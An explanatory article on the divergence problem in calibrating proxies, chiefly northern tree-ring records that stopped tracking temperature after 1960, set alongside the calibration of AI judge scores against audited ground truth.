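# The divergence problem in proxy calibration: tree rings, ice cores, sediments and AI metrics

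## How a proxy is calibrated, and what the overlap can show

A proxy is an easy measurement that people use in place of a quantity that is difficult or impossible to measure directly. The width of a tree ring can serve as a proxy for the temperature of a summer before thermometers existed, and an automatic score can serve as a proxy for the opinion of an expert who has no time to read a million chatbot answers. The ground truth is the more direct measurement, such as a thermometer reading or a careful human judgement, and it has errors of its own. The overlap is the set of times or cases for which both proxy and ground truth exist. Calibration means fitting a rule that turns a proxy value into an estimate of the ground truth, which is possible only on the overlap.

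People then apply the rule outside the overlap, where they usually cannot check it, and it sometimes fails. Climate scientists use the word divergence for a systematic gap between a calibrated proxy and the ground truth. The term "divergence problem" comes from the best-known case, in which many northern tree-ring records stopped tracking rising temperatures after about 1960. Developers of AI systems now calibrate easily obtained scores in much the same way and run into related failures.

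### A tree and a chatbot

Near the treeline, the upper or northern limit of forest, cold restricts tree growth. The National Research Council's *Tree Rings* (2006), a chapter in a review of temperature reconstructions for the last 2,000 years, cites an estimate that one degree Celsius of warming raises plant productivity in a cool northern climate by about 10 percent if water and nutrients are sufficient. It also describes two years of measurements on stone pines in the Alps, whose trunks stopped thickening whenever the air fell below 5 °C. These findings give a physical reason to expect wide rings from warm summers. A researcher with wood cores from such trees and a century of readings from a nearby weather station can fit a rule relating ring width to temperature over that century, then use it to estimate earlier temperatures from older rings.

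A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce text. Chatbots run on such models. A judge is a language model that developers use to score the outputs of an AI system. An audit is a slower check in which somebody, usually an expert, examines an output carefully. An audited case is an output that has ground truth from an audit.

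Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a judge on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. They ran five configurations of a chatbot on the prompts, obtained ground truth for a small share of the answers, and used the fitted rule to convert the judge's scores on the rest. With ground truth for 5 percent of the answers, the method put 99 percent of pairs of configurations in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost. The ground truth came from GPT-5 rather than from people, and GPT-5's scores cost sixteen times as much as the judge's. The study therefore tested how well a cheap score can recover an expensive one, but not how well either matches what users want.

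Landesberg and Narayan carried the rule over to four of the five configurations. It worked for three of them, but for the fourth, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers, it overestimated the ground truth by 0.31 on average.

### Fitting the rule

Calibration begins with the choice of a target. *Paleoclimatology* (Bradley, 1999), a textbook on past climates, describes how tree-ring researchers relate ring measurements to each month's temperature and rainfall to find out which months govern growth. For Scots pines in northern Scandinavia, the density of the wood that forms late in the season rose with April to August temperatures. The researchers ran the calculation separately for 1876–1925 and 1926–1975 to see whether the pattern held. Calibrating a language model used as a judge involves a similar choice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes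 the share of a model's answers that are correct from the rate at which people prefer its answers to another model's. A judge can help estimate either quantity, and both require human labels.

Raw ring widths also need some preparation, because a tree generally lays down narrower rings as it ages. Analysts fit a growth curve and divide each width by the value of the curve for that year. Then comes the rule itself. With a target T and a proxy P, the simplest one is a straight line:

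T̂ = a + bP

The hat marks an estimate, and a and b minimize the sum of squared errors over the overlap.

The National Research Council's *Statistical Background* (2006), another chapter of the same review, names two assumptions behind this line. Linearity means that the average temperature for a given proxy value lies on a straight line. Stationarity means that the relation between proxy and ground truth is the same outside the overlap as inside it, even if the temperatures themselves drift by any amount. Geologists call this second assumption uniformitarianism, the principle that natural processes worked in the past as they work today, and all reconstructions of past climate depend on it.

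A temperature series reconstructed with a least-squares line varies less than the real one did, because summers with identical rings had somewhat different temperatures and the line gives them all the same one. Climate researchers have demonstrated this in a climate model, where they knew every temperature. They added noise to simulated temperatures to make artificial proxies, and the more noise they added, the less the reconstruction varied. Other fitting methods restore the lost variation, but the National Research Council points out that their errors are larger on average.

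### Checking the rule on held-out data

A rule can fit its own calibration data well by accident, particularly if the analyst tried many proxies. Verification guards against this: the analyst sets aside part of the overlap, fits the rule on the remainder, and compares its estimates with the ground truth in the part set aside. Climate scientists commonly report two scores, the reduction of error (RE) and the coefficient of efficiency (CE):

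RE = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − calibration mean)²

CE = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − verification mean)²

Here y is an observed temperature, ŷ is the estimate, and both sums run over the verification years. Each score compares the reconstruction with a forecast that gives the same temperature every year. RE uses the average of the calibration period as that temperature. CE uses the average of the verification period, which could not have been known in advance, so CE is the harder test. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, 0 means the reconstruction does no better than the constant forecast, and a negative score means it does worse.

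Suppose, as an invented example, that summers averaged 10 °C over the calibration period and that four verification summers were warmer.

| Summer | Observed (°C) | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 11 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| RE | | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| CE | | −0.50 | 0.82 |

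Predicting 10, the calibration mean, every year gives squared errors of 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. Predicting 11.5, the verification mean, gives a total of only 1. Reconstruction A therefore has an RE of 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85 and a CE of 1 − 1.5/1 = −0.5. It captures the overall warming between the two periods but not which verification summers were warmer than the others. The denominator of RE always exceeds that of CE by the number of years times the squared difference between the two means (here 4 × 1.5² = 9), so CE can never exceed RE, and a large shift in climate between the two periods can inflate RE.

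Correlation is a weaker check than either. The National Research Council gives an example of a hypothetical reconstruction that correlates perfectly with the true temperatures but has a CE of −18.9, because it rises and falls at the right times but its values are far off. Correlation can miss real divergence in the same way. Esper and Frank (2009), in *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research*, note that year-to-year changes in tree rings may still follow temperature closely while the rings lose part of the long-term warming trend. Similarly, according to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a judge can keep answers in the right order after a change of task while its stated probabilities become unusable. This may not matter to someone who needs only a ranking, but it matters to anyone who accepts every answer with a score above 0.8.

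Verification also has too little data on the slow variations that matter most in a reconstruction. One widely discussed reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperature had 45 years of verification data. For variations on the scale of a decade or longer, the National Research Council calculates that 45 years amount to about nine independent pieces of information, too few to measure skill adequately. A later reconstruction by the same procedure had CE values between 0.103 and −0.215, depending on how far back it went. Scores that low mean wide error bars, but in the Council's view such a reconstruction can still be useful, since the error range may be narrow enough to support a particular conclusion.

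### What the error bars cover

Those error bars come mostly from scatter. Around the calibration line the observed temperatures lie a little above or below, and their typical distance from the line, s, carries over to every new estimate. For a new proxy value P₀, the standard 95 percent range is T̂ plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (P₀ − P̄)² / Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)²)

where n is the number of years in the calibration, P̄ is their average proxy value, the Pᵢ are the individual values, and t is a constant close to 2. The "1" under the root stands for the scatter of individual years. The other two terms stand for doubt about where exactly the line runs.

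More data reduce the uncertainty about the line but not the scatter around it. If s is 0.6 degrees, then in the middle of the calibration range 50 years of data give a range of about ±1.22 degrees, and 500 years give ±1.18. A better proxy would help more, either one that scatters less at a given temperature or one that responds more steeply. If a degree of warmth adds ten units of growth and growth scatters by six units, the scatter amounts to roughly 0.6 degrees. If a degree added only five units, the same scatter would amount to roughly 1.2 degrees. A second measured variable that explains part of the scatter also helps. Towards the edges of the range the last term matters more, and it widens the error bars for proxy values outside the calibration data.

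All of this assumes that the line fitted to the overlap also holds outside it. The scatter s is measured only in the overlap, and the formula has no term for the possibility that growth and temperature were related differently in the year 1200, so an estimate with a narrow error bar can still be badly wrong. The National Research Council warns that such a calculation gives "only the statistical uncertainty" and that other sources of error need a scientific treatment for each proxy.

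An invented example makes the point without any noise at all. Suppose that a species of tree grows best at 12 °C and that its growth G depends on summer temperature T by the formula

G = 100 − 2(T − 12)²

Suppose also that every summer in the overlap fell between 8 and 11 degrees. Growth is then 68 at 8 degrees, 82 at 9, 92 at 10 and 98 at 11. A researcher with data from only these summers finds that growth rises with warmth, draws a smooth curve through the points, and uses it to convert growth into temperature. The curve gives the exact temperature of held-out summers between 8 and 11 degrees, so RE and CE are both 1 and the calculated error bar has zero width.

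The next summer is 14 degrees. That is too hot for the tree, and its growth is 100 − 2 × 2² = 92. The researcher looks up 92 on the curve and gets 10 degrees, which is four degrees too cold. A summer of 16 degrees gives growth of 68, which the curve converts into 8 degrees, so the hottest summer in the record looks like one of the coldest. A straight line fitted to the four round-number summers explains 97 percent of the variance in temperature, but it still converts the 14-degree summer into 10.2 degrees.

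Error bars, the usual safeguard, don't help here either. They widen when a proxy value lies outside the calibrated range, but 92 lies well inside it. The temperature was outside the range, but nobody measured it. Climate Audit's *On the Divergence Problem* (2008), a blog post, presents a similar argument by the ecologist Craig Loehle, who applied a straight line to a curve that rises and then falls. In his version, the error can produce divergence in a warming present and can also erase warm periods from the reconstructed past. The numbers used here are invented, so finding out whether real trees behave this way requires measurements.

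### Five ways to fail

In that example, the tree's relation to temperature followed one formula throughout. The proxy failed because the inputs went outside the calibrated range, and the researcher had seen only one side of the curve. An AI judge can fail in the same way if it is audited on short, easy questions and developers then use its scores on long, hard ones. An estimate outside the calibrated range needs a scientific reason to believe that the curve continues as drawn.

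A changed relation between proxy and ground truth is a different problem, and it can arise even at temperatures that were common in the overlap. The same ring width then corresponds to a different temperature than it used to, and the old calibration data don't show the new relation. Fiedler measured a comparable difference in a judge. He used Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. A correction fitted on one model's answers would have been wrong for the other's, even though the subject and the judge were the same.

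A calibration can also fail because a second influence on growth was constant during the overlap and changed at another time. If growth follows G = α + βT + γZ, where Z is something other than temperature, and Z never varied during the overlap, its effect is absorbed into the fitted constant and no amount of data from the overlap can reveal it. When Z later changes by an amount d, every temperature estimate is off by γd/β. Averaging over more trees does not reduce this error, because they all share the same Z. Carbon dioxide may be such an influence on old bristlecone pines in California that keep only a strip of living bark. The National Research Council reports that these trees are sensitive to higher concentrations of the gas, so a calibration from a time of steady carbon dioxide would yield temperature estimates that are too high. The evidence for this sensitivity in trees with full bark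 is less conclusive, and the Council recommends leaving strip-bark samples out of temperature reconstructions.

For judges, Z can be the length of an answer. Landesberg and Narayan observe that judges often reward longer answers regardless of quality, and their method can account for length in the calibration. Such a correction works only for causes that somebody has thought to measure, and only if those causes varied enough in the audited cases to show their effect.

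Ground truth may also come from an unrepresentative part of the cases. Statisticians speak of selective labels when ground truth exists only for cases selected by some earlier decision, as when reviewers at a company look mainly at what a filter has flagged. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Meta estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but the labelled accounts came from a review queue full of suspicious ones. Scams made up 31.9 percent of the labelled accounts, and the estimate fell to 3.0 percent after reweighting to resemble the whole platform. (The company altered its published figures somewhat for confidentiality, and the lower number is a best estimate.) Held-out cases from the same queue share the bias, so ordinary verification does not detect it. A random audit removes the bias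 by obtaining ground truth for a randomly chosen share of the cases that would otherwise go unexamined.

Finally, people can optimise against the proxy. Developers of AI systems pick, tune and train their systems using the same scores they use to evaluate them, whereas a tree's growth isn't affected by later measurement. If a team tries fifty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to keep a version that the judge overrates, even if the judge's errors were harmless on average before selection. Landesberg and Narayan describe the common outcome, in which the judge favours version A, the team ships it, and users hate it. An ordinary change of setting is a separate cause of failure. Afrin and Shihab isolate it by holding the judge and the set of answers fixed, and they find that calibrations can fail across tasks even when nobody is optimising against the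 judge.

Several of these failures can occur together, and the gap between proxy and ground truth does not reveal which one caused it. They also need different remedies. Measuring a second cause does not correct for selective labels, and even a perfectly random audit of last year's answers cannot show the effect of training the system against the score since then.

### Why the overlap is not enough

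Data from the overlap can refute stationarity. If a rule fitted to 1876–1925 fails badly in 1926–1975, and the thermometers are sound, the relation has changed or was never there. Success is weaker evidence for stationarity, because infinitely many other relations match the fitted one within the overlap and differ from it elsewhere. All of them would have produced the same calibration data, RE, CE and error bars, so no statistic that uses those data alone can identify the true one.

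Bradley gives two examples. For northern Scandinavia, researchers calibrated summer temperature twice, on separate parts of the thermometer record. The calibrations explained 69 and 56 percent of the variance, and each passed verification on the other's years, but the two reconstructions still differed in important ways for earlier centuries. In the northern Ural Mountains, one reconstruction used ring widths and another used wood density, with different corrections for the age of the trees. They gave similar results in the calibration and verification periods but differed widely further back, and Bradley writes that there was "no a priori warning" of this. The overlap was too short to reveal a method that lost slow changes in climate.

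Afrin and Shihab prove the corresponding limit for judges. Their analyst has more to work with than the climatologist does, with audited cases from an old task and all the answers and judge scores, but no ground truth, from a new one. They show that no procedure can guarantee a calibrated result without some assumption about how correctness relates to answers and scores in the new task. For example, a quarter of the new task's answers might be correct whatever their score, or three quarters might be. The analyst would see the same answers and scores in both cases, so any probabilities they assign must be off by at least 0.25 on average in one of the two.

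So the grounds for trusting a proxy outside the overlap have to come from elsewhere. One source is an assumption justified by, for example, the physiology that ties growth at the treeline to warmth. Another is independent evidence. Bradley recommends comparing tree-ring reconstructions with historical documents, glacier advances and pollen in lake mud at intervals along the whole record, not just at its recent end. A third is new ground truth from the setting where the proxy will be used. AI developers can often buy this, but nobody can collect it for the summer of 1200.

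Landesberg and Narayan build their method around that last option. Statisticians use the term "transport" for applying a calibration from one setting to another. Transport succeeds on average when the mean error, Y − f(S), is zero over the new cases, where S is the judge score, f the fitted rule and Y the ground truth. A small random sample of audited cases is enough to test this condition, and the test exposed the unhelpful chatbot. But large errors on individual answers can cancel out, a small sample can miss a small bias, and a pass for this month's system doesn't guarantee that the next one will pass.

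## Northern tree rings after 1960

In the 1990s, researchers comparing recent tree rings with temperatures from weather stations in the far north began to report the divergence. Summers had warmed, but the rings at many northern sites implied much less warming, or none.

### Ring width and wood density

At some northern sites, tree trunks thicken for only about four weeks a year, so a summer cold spell can prevent a large share of the year's growth. Trees in milder places have longer growing seasons, and water, light and competition affect their growth more. Researchers who want a temperature proxy therefore sample trees near the northern or upper limit of forest.

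Researchers measure two things in each tree ring. The first is ring width, the thickness of wood that the tree added in a year. It depends mostly on the warm season, though not only on that year's summer. *Extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere land temperature variability over the past 1000 years* (Cook, Esper and D'Arrigo, 2004) points out that temperatures at other times of year affect needles and fine roots, that winter conditions affect how soon the soil thaws, and that a good or bad summer also influences the next year's ring.

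Late in the growing season, a conifer makes cells with thicker walls, called latewood, which appear as the dark edge of the ring. Maximum latewood density is the highest density in each year's ring, and laboratories measure it by X-raying a thin slice of wood. It depends on how much the cell walls thicken before growth stops, so it reflects a narrower part of the year than ring width does. In northern conifers, it also usually follows summer temperature more closely.

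Ring width and density can lead to different temperature histories. Jacoby and D'Arrigo (1995), in *Tree ring width and density evidence of climatic and potential forest change*, measured both in the same Alaskan trees. Ring widths indicated that annual temperatures had peaked in the 1940s and were still near their highest level in three centuries. Density indicated that summers were warm, but no warmer than some before 1900.

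### From Alaska to the whole north

The same study contained the first report of divergence. Jacoby and D'Arrigo noticed that white spruce near the treeline in interior and northern Alaska had followed temperature less closely in recent decades, and they suspected that warmer and drier years were changing how the trees responded.

In *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests*, a review of the subject, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007) extended the comparison to about 2000 with ring widths from five parts of Alaska. To test whether the rings had merely missed a long-term trend, they removed the trend by comparing year-to-year changes in growth with year-to-year changes in June and July temperature. The correlation was 0.62 for 1910–1969 and 0.31 for 1970–2002, so the variance shared by the two series (the square of the correlation) fell from about 38 percent to about 10 percent.

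The later period is short, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time if the true relation had never changed and each year were independent of the others. But the rainfall data strengthen the case for a real change. Growth correlated weakly and negatively with July and August precipitation early in the century, but positively, at 0.3 to 0.4, by the end, as expected if the trees had become short of water.

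Keith Briffa, a climatologist at the University of East Anglia, and his colleagues then found divergence on a far larger scale. In *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998), they averaged wood density from hundreds of sites across North America and Eurasia. The average had followed summer temperature well, but in the second half of the twentieth century density fell while temperatures rose. In a companion paper based on more than 300 sites, *Trees tell of past climates* (1998), Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues separated fast variations from slow ones. From year to year, density and temperature had a correlation of about 0.7 over 1881–1981. When both series were smoothed to show decade-to-decade changes, the correlation was 0.89 for 1881–1960, but adding the 21 years from 1961 to 1981 lowered it to 0.64.

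On average across the north, trees still produced denser wood in warm summers than in cool ones, but long-term warming no longer raised the density. In Alaska, the year-to-year relation weakened too. Researchers call both failures divergence.

Some northern forests were unaffected. Siberian pines at Sol Dav in Mongolia grew faster as the climate warmed. D'Arrigo and colleagues list more than a dozen other studies that found no divergence, some of them from further south. Any explanation of the divergence also has to account for these sites.

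### A Yukon hillside and its thermometer

In *Thresholds for warming-induced growth decline at elevational tree line in the Yukon*, D'Arrigo, Kaufmann and colleagues (2004) studied a single stand of white spruce at Twisted Tree Heartrot Hill, in Canada's Yukon Territory. They fitted a straight line predicting growth from temperature to data from before 1965, and it consistently overestimated growth for 1965–1999. They also fitted a curve, in which growth increased with temperature up to means of 12.4 °C in July and 10.0 °C in August, then declined. Temperatures had consistently exceeded both values since the 1960s.

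These trees may therefore resemble the hypothetical tree that grew best at 12 °C, for which the calibration reconstructed the hottest summers as cool.

The temperatures in this study came from a weather station at Dawson. Station records often contain jumps unrelated to climate, for example when somebody moves the thermometer, and climatologists try to remove them by comparing stations with their neighbours. Two organisations had corrected the same raw data from Dawson, and the version from a global database showed more warming over the twentieth century than the version from a Canadian one. The Yukon study used the global version, partly because it agreed better with other stations in the region.

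In their later review, D'Arrigo and colleagues reconsidered their result. If the Canadian version of the temperature record is more accurate, the divergence on the hillside remains but is considerably smaller, and the best temperatures for growth differ from those they had published. Some of the proxy's apparent failure could therefore be an error in the temperature record. This is a general difficulty in the far north, where stations are few, their records are short, and most stand lower than the trees and some distance away. Having few neighbouring stations for comparison also makes a station's record harder to correct.

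### The proposed causes

Drought is the explanation with the most local evidence. Warm air dries the soil, so water can replace temperature as the main limit on a tree's growth. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, a 2000 study by Barber and colleagues compared ring width, density and carbon isotopes from 20 white spruce stands in interior Alaska with a combined index of temperature and rainfall. The late twentieth century was exceptionally warm and dry by that index, and the fastest-growing trees had lost the most sensitivity to temperature. Lloyd and Fastie found that at eight Alaskan treeline sites, warmth went with poorer growth after about 1950 everywhere except in the wettest region, as the drought hypothesis predicts. More recently, according to ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic research institutions, July temperature and annual precipitation at Fairbanks have moved outside the range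 in which white spruce used to grow in North America.

Drought does not seem to explain every site, though. *Climatic drivers of tree growth at tree line in Southwest Yukon change over time and vary between landscapes* (2018) reports that growth there responded less to summer temperature in warm periods but did not increase with summer rain. After 1976, growth began to increase with the depth of spring snow. The paper attributes this to warm springs, which thin the snowpack and leave the soil drier at the start of the season.

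A thermal threshold, a temperature above which growth declines, could have the same effect even where water is plentiful. The Yukon hillside is the main example. But hot summers are often dry, and a curve fitted to temperature alone cannot separate the effects of heat and drought. If the threshold is fixed, the occasional very hot summer before 1960 should also have left a narrow ring, which researchers can check.

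Vaganov and colleagues proposed in 1999 that late snowmelt caused the divergence in the Siberian Arctic. Winter precipitation there had increased since the 1960s. Deeper snow takes longer to melt, so growth starts later and the trees can't use the warmth of early summer. They supported this explanation with a computer model of tree growth. More snow thus appears to have reduced growth in Siberia, although it was associated with more growth in the southwest Yukon.

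Reduced sunlight is another possible cause. Changes in cloud and air pollution cut the sunlight reaching the ground by an estimated 4 to 6 percent on average between 1961 and 1990, a decline known as global dimming. Measurements at many Arctic sites show a fall of 3.7 percent per decade. D'Arrigo and colleagues argue that dimming should matter most in the north, where forests are cloudy and the growing season is short. In dry regions further south, weaker sun can help trees because they lose less water. The hypothesis matches where the divergence occurs and roughly when, but this evidence is circumstantial. Sunlight recovered in many places from about 1990 as the air became cleaner, and if dimming were the main cause, tree growth there should have recovered too.

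A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which impaired photosynthesis in some experiments. In 2004 Briffa and two colleagues compared satellite measurements of ozone with the errors that remained after they calibrated wood density against temperature. They found marginally significant correlations in some northern regions and called the work preliminary. The satellite data begin in 1979, about two decades after the divergence began, so they don't cover its onset.

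The last candidate explanation is that the ground truth was poorly chosen. Working in the mountains of western Canada, Wilson and Luckman noticed that nights had warmed faster than days. Growth near the treeline may depend mainly on daytime warmth. If so, a calibration against the average of day and night temperatures will show a gap even if the trees respond to warmth as they always did. When they used daily maximum temperatures instead, the divergence disappeared. Youngblut and Luckman later obtained a similar result in the southwest Yukon.

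Wilson and colleagues reconstructed temperatures for the whole hemisphere from 15 tree-ring series that matched their local temperatures. The reconstruction showed warming of 0.18 °C per decade between 1970 and 2000, while annual mean temperature over land rose by 0.32 °C per decade. The gap disappeared when they calibrated the reconstruction against maximum temperatures from May to August instead. It is impressive that one change of target can remove the whole discrepancy, but the researchers knew about it when they made the change, and someone who can choose among several months and kinds of temperature has a fair chance of finding a combination that fits. The results would be more convincing if the same target, fixed in advance, also worked for new sites and later years.

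### Causes that changed together

Suppose trees at one site grew 12 units less than the calibration predicted, over decades in which a drought index rose by 4 units and sunlight fell by 4 units. Each unit of drought might have reduced growth by 3 units, while the loss of sunlight had no effect. Sunlight might instead have caused the whole shortfall, or each unit of change in either might have reduced growth by 1.5 units. All three explanations fit the data exactly.

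In the same few decades, the north became warmer, parts of it became drier or snowier, less sunlight reached the ground and the ozone layer thinned. Some of these changes also influence one another. The haze and cloud behind global dimming may have made days warm more slowly than nights, so dimmed sunlight and the choice of which temperature to calibrate against could both be part of one explanation.

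Comparing trees that share some conditions but not others can help separate the possible causes of divergence. At eight sites around the Arctic, Wilmking and colleagues found that some trees grew better with recent warming while others at the same site grew worse. Neighbouring trees are exposed to the same changes in sunlight and ozone, so those changes cannot explain the difference unless a local factor, such as slope or the depth of frozen soil, is also involved. *Temperature-growth divergence in white spruce forests of Old Crow Flats, Yukon Territory* describes a comparable split among 23 sites. Growth was similar across all of them until the 1930s, after which one group grew poorly in the year following a hot July and the other grew well in years with a warm June. That split began some decades before the measured fall in sunlight.

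Briffa and his colleagues argued that a decline across so much of the hemisphere requires a cause on the same scale. Local dry spells would be unlikely to begin everywhere at once. D'Arrigo and colleagues found no pattern that favoured one cause, and concluded that several probably operate in combinations that vary by place and species. They also warned that how analysts remove the age trend can distort the most recent years of a record. A 2026 resampling of northern trees has since examined how much of the divergence came from sampling and method.

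### Looking for earlier failures

Researchers know about the divergence only because they had thermometer readings to compare with the tree rings. If every northern weather station had closed in 1960, they would have had a calibration with a decadal correlation of 0.89, and they would have concluded from the later fall in wood density that northern summers were getting cooler. They have no readings to check against for the centuries before thermometers, so an earlier failure of the same kind would look like an ordinary cool period.

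Cook and colleagues looked for such failures by using trees farther south in place of the missing thermometer records. They had 14 tree-ring records, six of them going back to the year 831. They averaged the eight records from between 55 and 70 degrees north and, separately, the six from between 30 and 55 degrees north, then smoothed both averages to keep only variations longer than about 50 years. Because recent divergence is concentrated in the north, any earlier failure of the same kind should also have made the northern average move away from the southern one.

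The two averages separated clearly after 1950, and the researchers saw no comparable gap earlier. They took this as evidence that human activity caused the modern gap.

The comparison is fairly good evidence against a long failure confined to the north between about 1200 and 1950, but weak evidence against other kinds of failure. The two averages would have stayed close if northern and southern trees had lost sensitivity together, and the smoothing would mostly have hidden a failure of ten or twenty years. The comparison also uses only fourteen sites. Extra carbon dioxide may have made some of the southern trees grow faster in the twentieth century, which would widen the modern gap and make earlier ones look small by comparison, although D'Arrigo and colleagues consider that effect very uncertain.

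The test is much weaker before 1200, when only six to ten sites have data, depending on the year. Cook and colleagues divided their trees into two groups by the shape of their age trend. The correlation between the groups was 0.52 from 1200 onwards and 0.08 before that. They think sparse data are the most likely reason for the weak early correlation, but regional differences in climate could have contributed.

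This is unfortunate, because the years around 1000 were the warmest in their reconstruction before the twentieth century. If heat or drought caused the modern divergence, an earlier one would be most likely then. Knowing that the modern cause was human does not help much. Pollution or damage to the ozone layer would have had no medieval equivalent, but if greenhouse warming pushed the trees past a threshold, natural warming could have done the same. Cook and colleagues write that whether trees lost sensitivity in earlier times is "unknown with any certainty".

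### Keeping or dropping the recent decades

Researchers calibrating a northern tree-ring record must decide how to handle the decades after 1960. Keeping them biases the result. In an invented example with four decades of data, ring indices of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to temperatures of 9, 10 and 11 °C in the first three decades. In the fourth, the trees diverge, and an index of 2 corresponds to 12 °C.

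A line through the first three decades is

temperature = 8 + index

and the least-squares line through all four is

temperature = 8.5 + index

Including the fourth decade makes every estimate of the past half a degree warmer. A medieval decade with an index of 3 comes out at 11.5 °C instead of 11 °C. The thermometer reading for the recent decade is 12 °C, so that decade appears only half a degree warmer than the medieval one, instead of a full degree. The rule also puts the recent decade at 10.5 °C, which is 1.5 degrees too low. In real data, the slope of the line can change as well. In 1998, *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth* warned that calibrations that ignore the divergence could make the past look too warm.

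Many researchers therefore leave out the recent decades. Jacoby and colleagues ended their calibration for the Taymyr Peninsula in Siberia at 1970. Others apply a correction to the recent rings, which requires some idea of how large the error is.

Briffa and colleagues note that leaving out the divergent decades shortens an overlap with temperature records that was already too short to verify slow changes in climate. It also removes the warmest years, which are the best available evidence of how the trees respond to unusual warmth. The scores from the remaining years apply only to the period in which the rule worked, so a researcher who relies on them needs a separate reason to think that the failure is confined to recent times. The comparison of northern and southern trees offers some support for this over the last eight centuries, but very little for the Middle Ages.

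If tree rings are unreliable after 1960, researchers comparing recent warmth with medieval warmth have to measure the first with thermometers and estimate the second from trees. Cook and colleagues estimated in this way that recent temperatures over northern land outside the tropics exceeded the warmest earlier period by about 0.3 °C. They noted that this figure leaves out the uncertainty in both sources. If the trees also responded too weakly to heat around the year 1000, the medieval peak was higher than the rings imply and the true margin is smaller. Divergence can therefore bias the comparison in either direction, depending on whether it occurred in the calibration period or in the period being reconstructed.

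### The graph that left out the decline

In November 2009 somebody published, without permission, about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit, where Briffa worked. In one from 1999, his colleague Phil Jones described preparing a graph of the past thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. He had added thermometer readings to the ends of several reconstructions, starting from 1961 in Briffa's series to "hide the decline".

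The decline was in the tree-ring series, at a time when measured temperatures were rising. Jones also called his method a "trick". Critics read the email as a confession of fraud, while Jones explained that by "trick" he had meant a clever way of solving a problem.

The university commissioned an inquiry under Muir Russell, a former civil servant. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) found that the graph was "misleading" because it did not indicate that one series stopped in 1960 or make clear that thermometer readings continued the curves. The caption mentioned instrumental records among the sources but not where they began. The panel did not object to cutting a series short or to joining proxy and thermometer data, provided that the graph or its caption explained this plainly.

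The panel concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. It also found that they had discussed divergence at length in their scientific papers. According to The Independent, panel member Geoffrey Boulton said that nobody had intended to mislead. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group critical of mainstream climate policy, argued that the inquiries were hurried and not independent enough of the people they investigated.

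That dispute is mostly about motives and procedure. The graph is flawed either way, because the cover showed thermometer readings instead of this proxy after 1960, the only years in which a reader could have seen the proxy fail. Russell and colleagues left climate scientists the harder question of whether the error ranges on published reconstructions allow enough for divergence.

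## How much of the tree-ring divergence came from sampling and method

Some of the gap between northern tree-ring records and thermometer readings may come from researchers' methods. Researchers choose which trees to sample, remove the effect of each tree's age and decide which months of temperature to compare with the rings. A poor choice at any step can make the tree-ring record show less warming than thermometers do, even if the trees' response to temperature hasn't changed.

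In *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (2026), Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues measured how much of the divergence disappears when researchers change their sampling or methods.

### The old method on new trees

The team sampled nine sites along the Rocky Mountains, from the Arctic treeline down to Colorado and Utah. White spruce grows at the five northern sites and Engelmann spruce at the four southern ones. At each site they sampled at least 50 living trees of mixed ages, some younger than 50 years. The 1998 study that found divergence across the hemisphere typically used 12 to 15 trees per site, and its density records ended in 1983, before most of the recent warming.

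Kunz and colleagues scaled each density record to match the mean and spread of local temperatures in 1893–1950, before the divergence. They applied the same scaling to 1951–2020 and subtracted the measured temperatures from the tree-based ones. Then they smoothed the differences over ten years, fitted a straight line to them and multiplied its slope by the length of the period. The result, which they call the residual trend, is zero if the tree-based temperatures rose as much as the measured ones, and −1 if they rose one degree less over the period.

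When the team followed the 1998 method, the new trees diverged too, and by 2020 the gap exceeded one degree. Better trees can't explain the later improvements, because every comparison that follows uses the same wood.

Larger and younger samples made little difference to the gap. The team tested this by repeating the analysis with only the oldest trees at each site, in numbers as small as those of 1998. For 1984–2020, the residual trend in the north was −0.97 degrees with the oldest trees and −0.86 with all trees. In the south it was −0.66 with the oldest and −0.74 with all. The measured benefit of large samples of mixed age was mainly a slightly closer match from year to year, although the paper's abstract lists them among the remedies for divergence.

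### Taking out a tree's age

The density of a conifer's latewood usually rises while the tree is young and then slowly declines. Removing this age effect is called detrending. It is difficult because a tree gets one year older with every calendar year, so in a single tree the age effect looks like a steady change in climate.

Suppose aging lowers a tree's wood density by one unit per decade and warming raises it by the same amount, so the measured density stays level. A curve fitted to this tree alone is also level, so the analyst finds no age effect to remove, and the record shows no warming. An analyst who knew from trees of other periods how fast density falls with age could add back one unit per decade and recover the warming.

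The 1998 study used the Hugershoff curve, a formula for a rise followed by a decline. Kunz and colleagues replaced it with a spline, a smooth curve that bends to follow the data, and made it more flexible in a tree's early years than in its later ones. They combined it with signal-free detrending, in which the analyst averages all the trees to estimate the signal they share in each calendar year, removes that signal from each tree's measurements, fits the age curves to what remains, and repeats these steps until the result settles. This makes the curves less likely to absorb a warming that affected all the trees. Trees of different ages help because trees of the same age would also share the effect of age.

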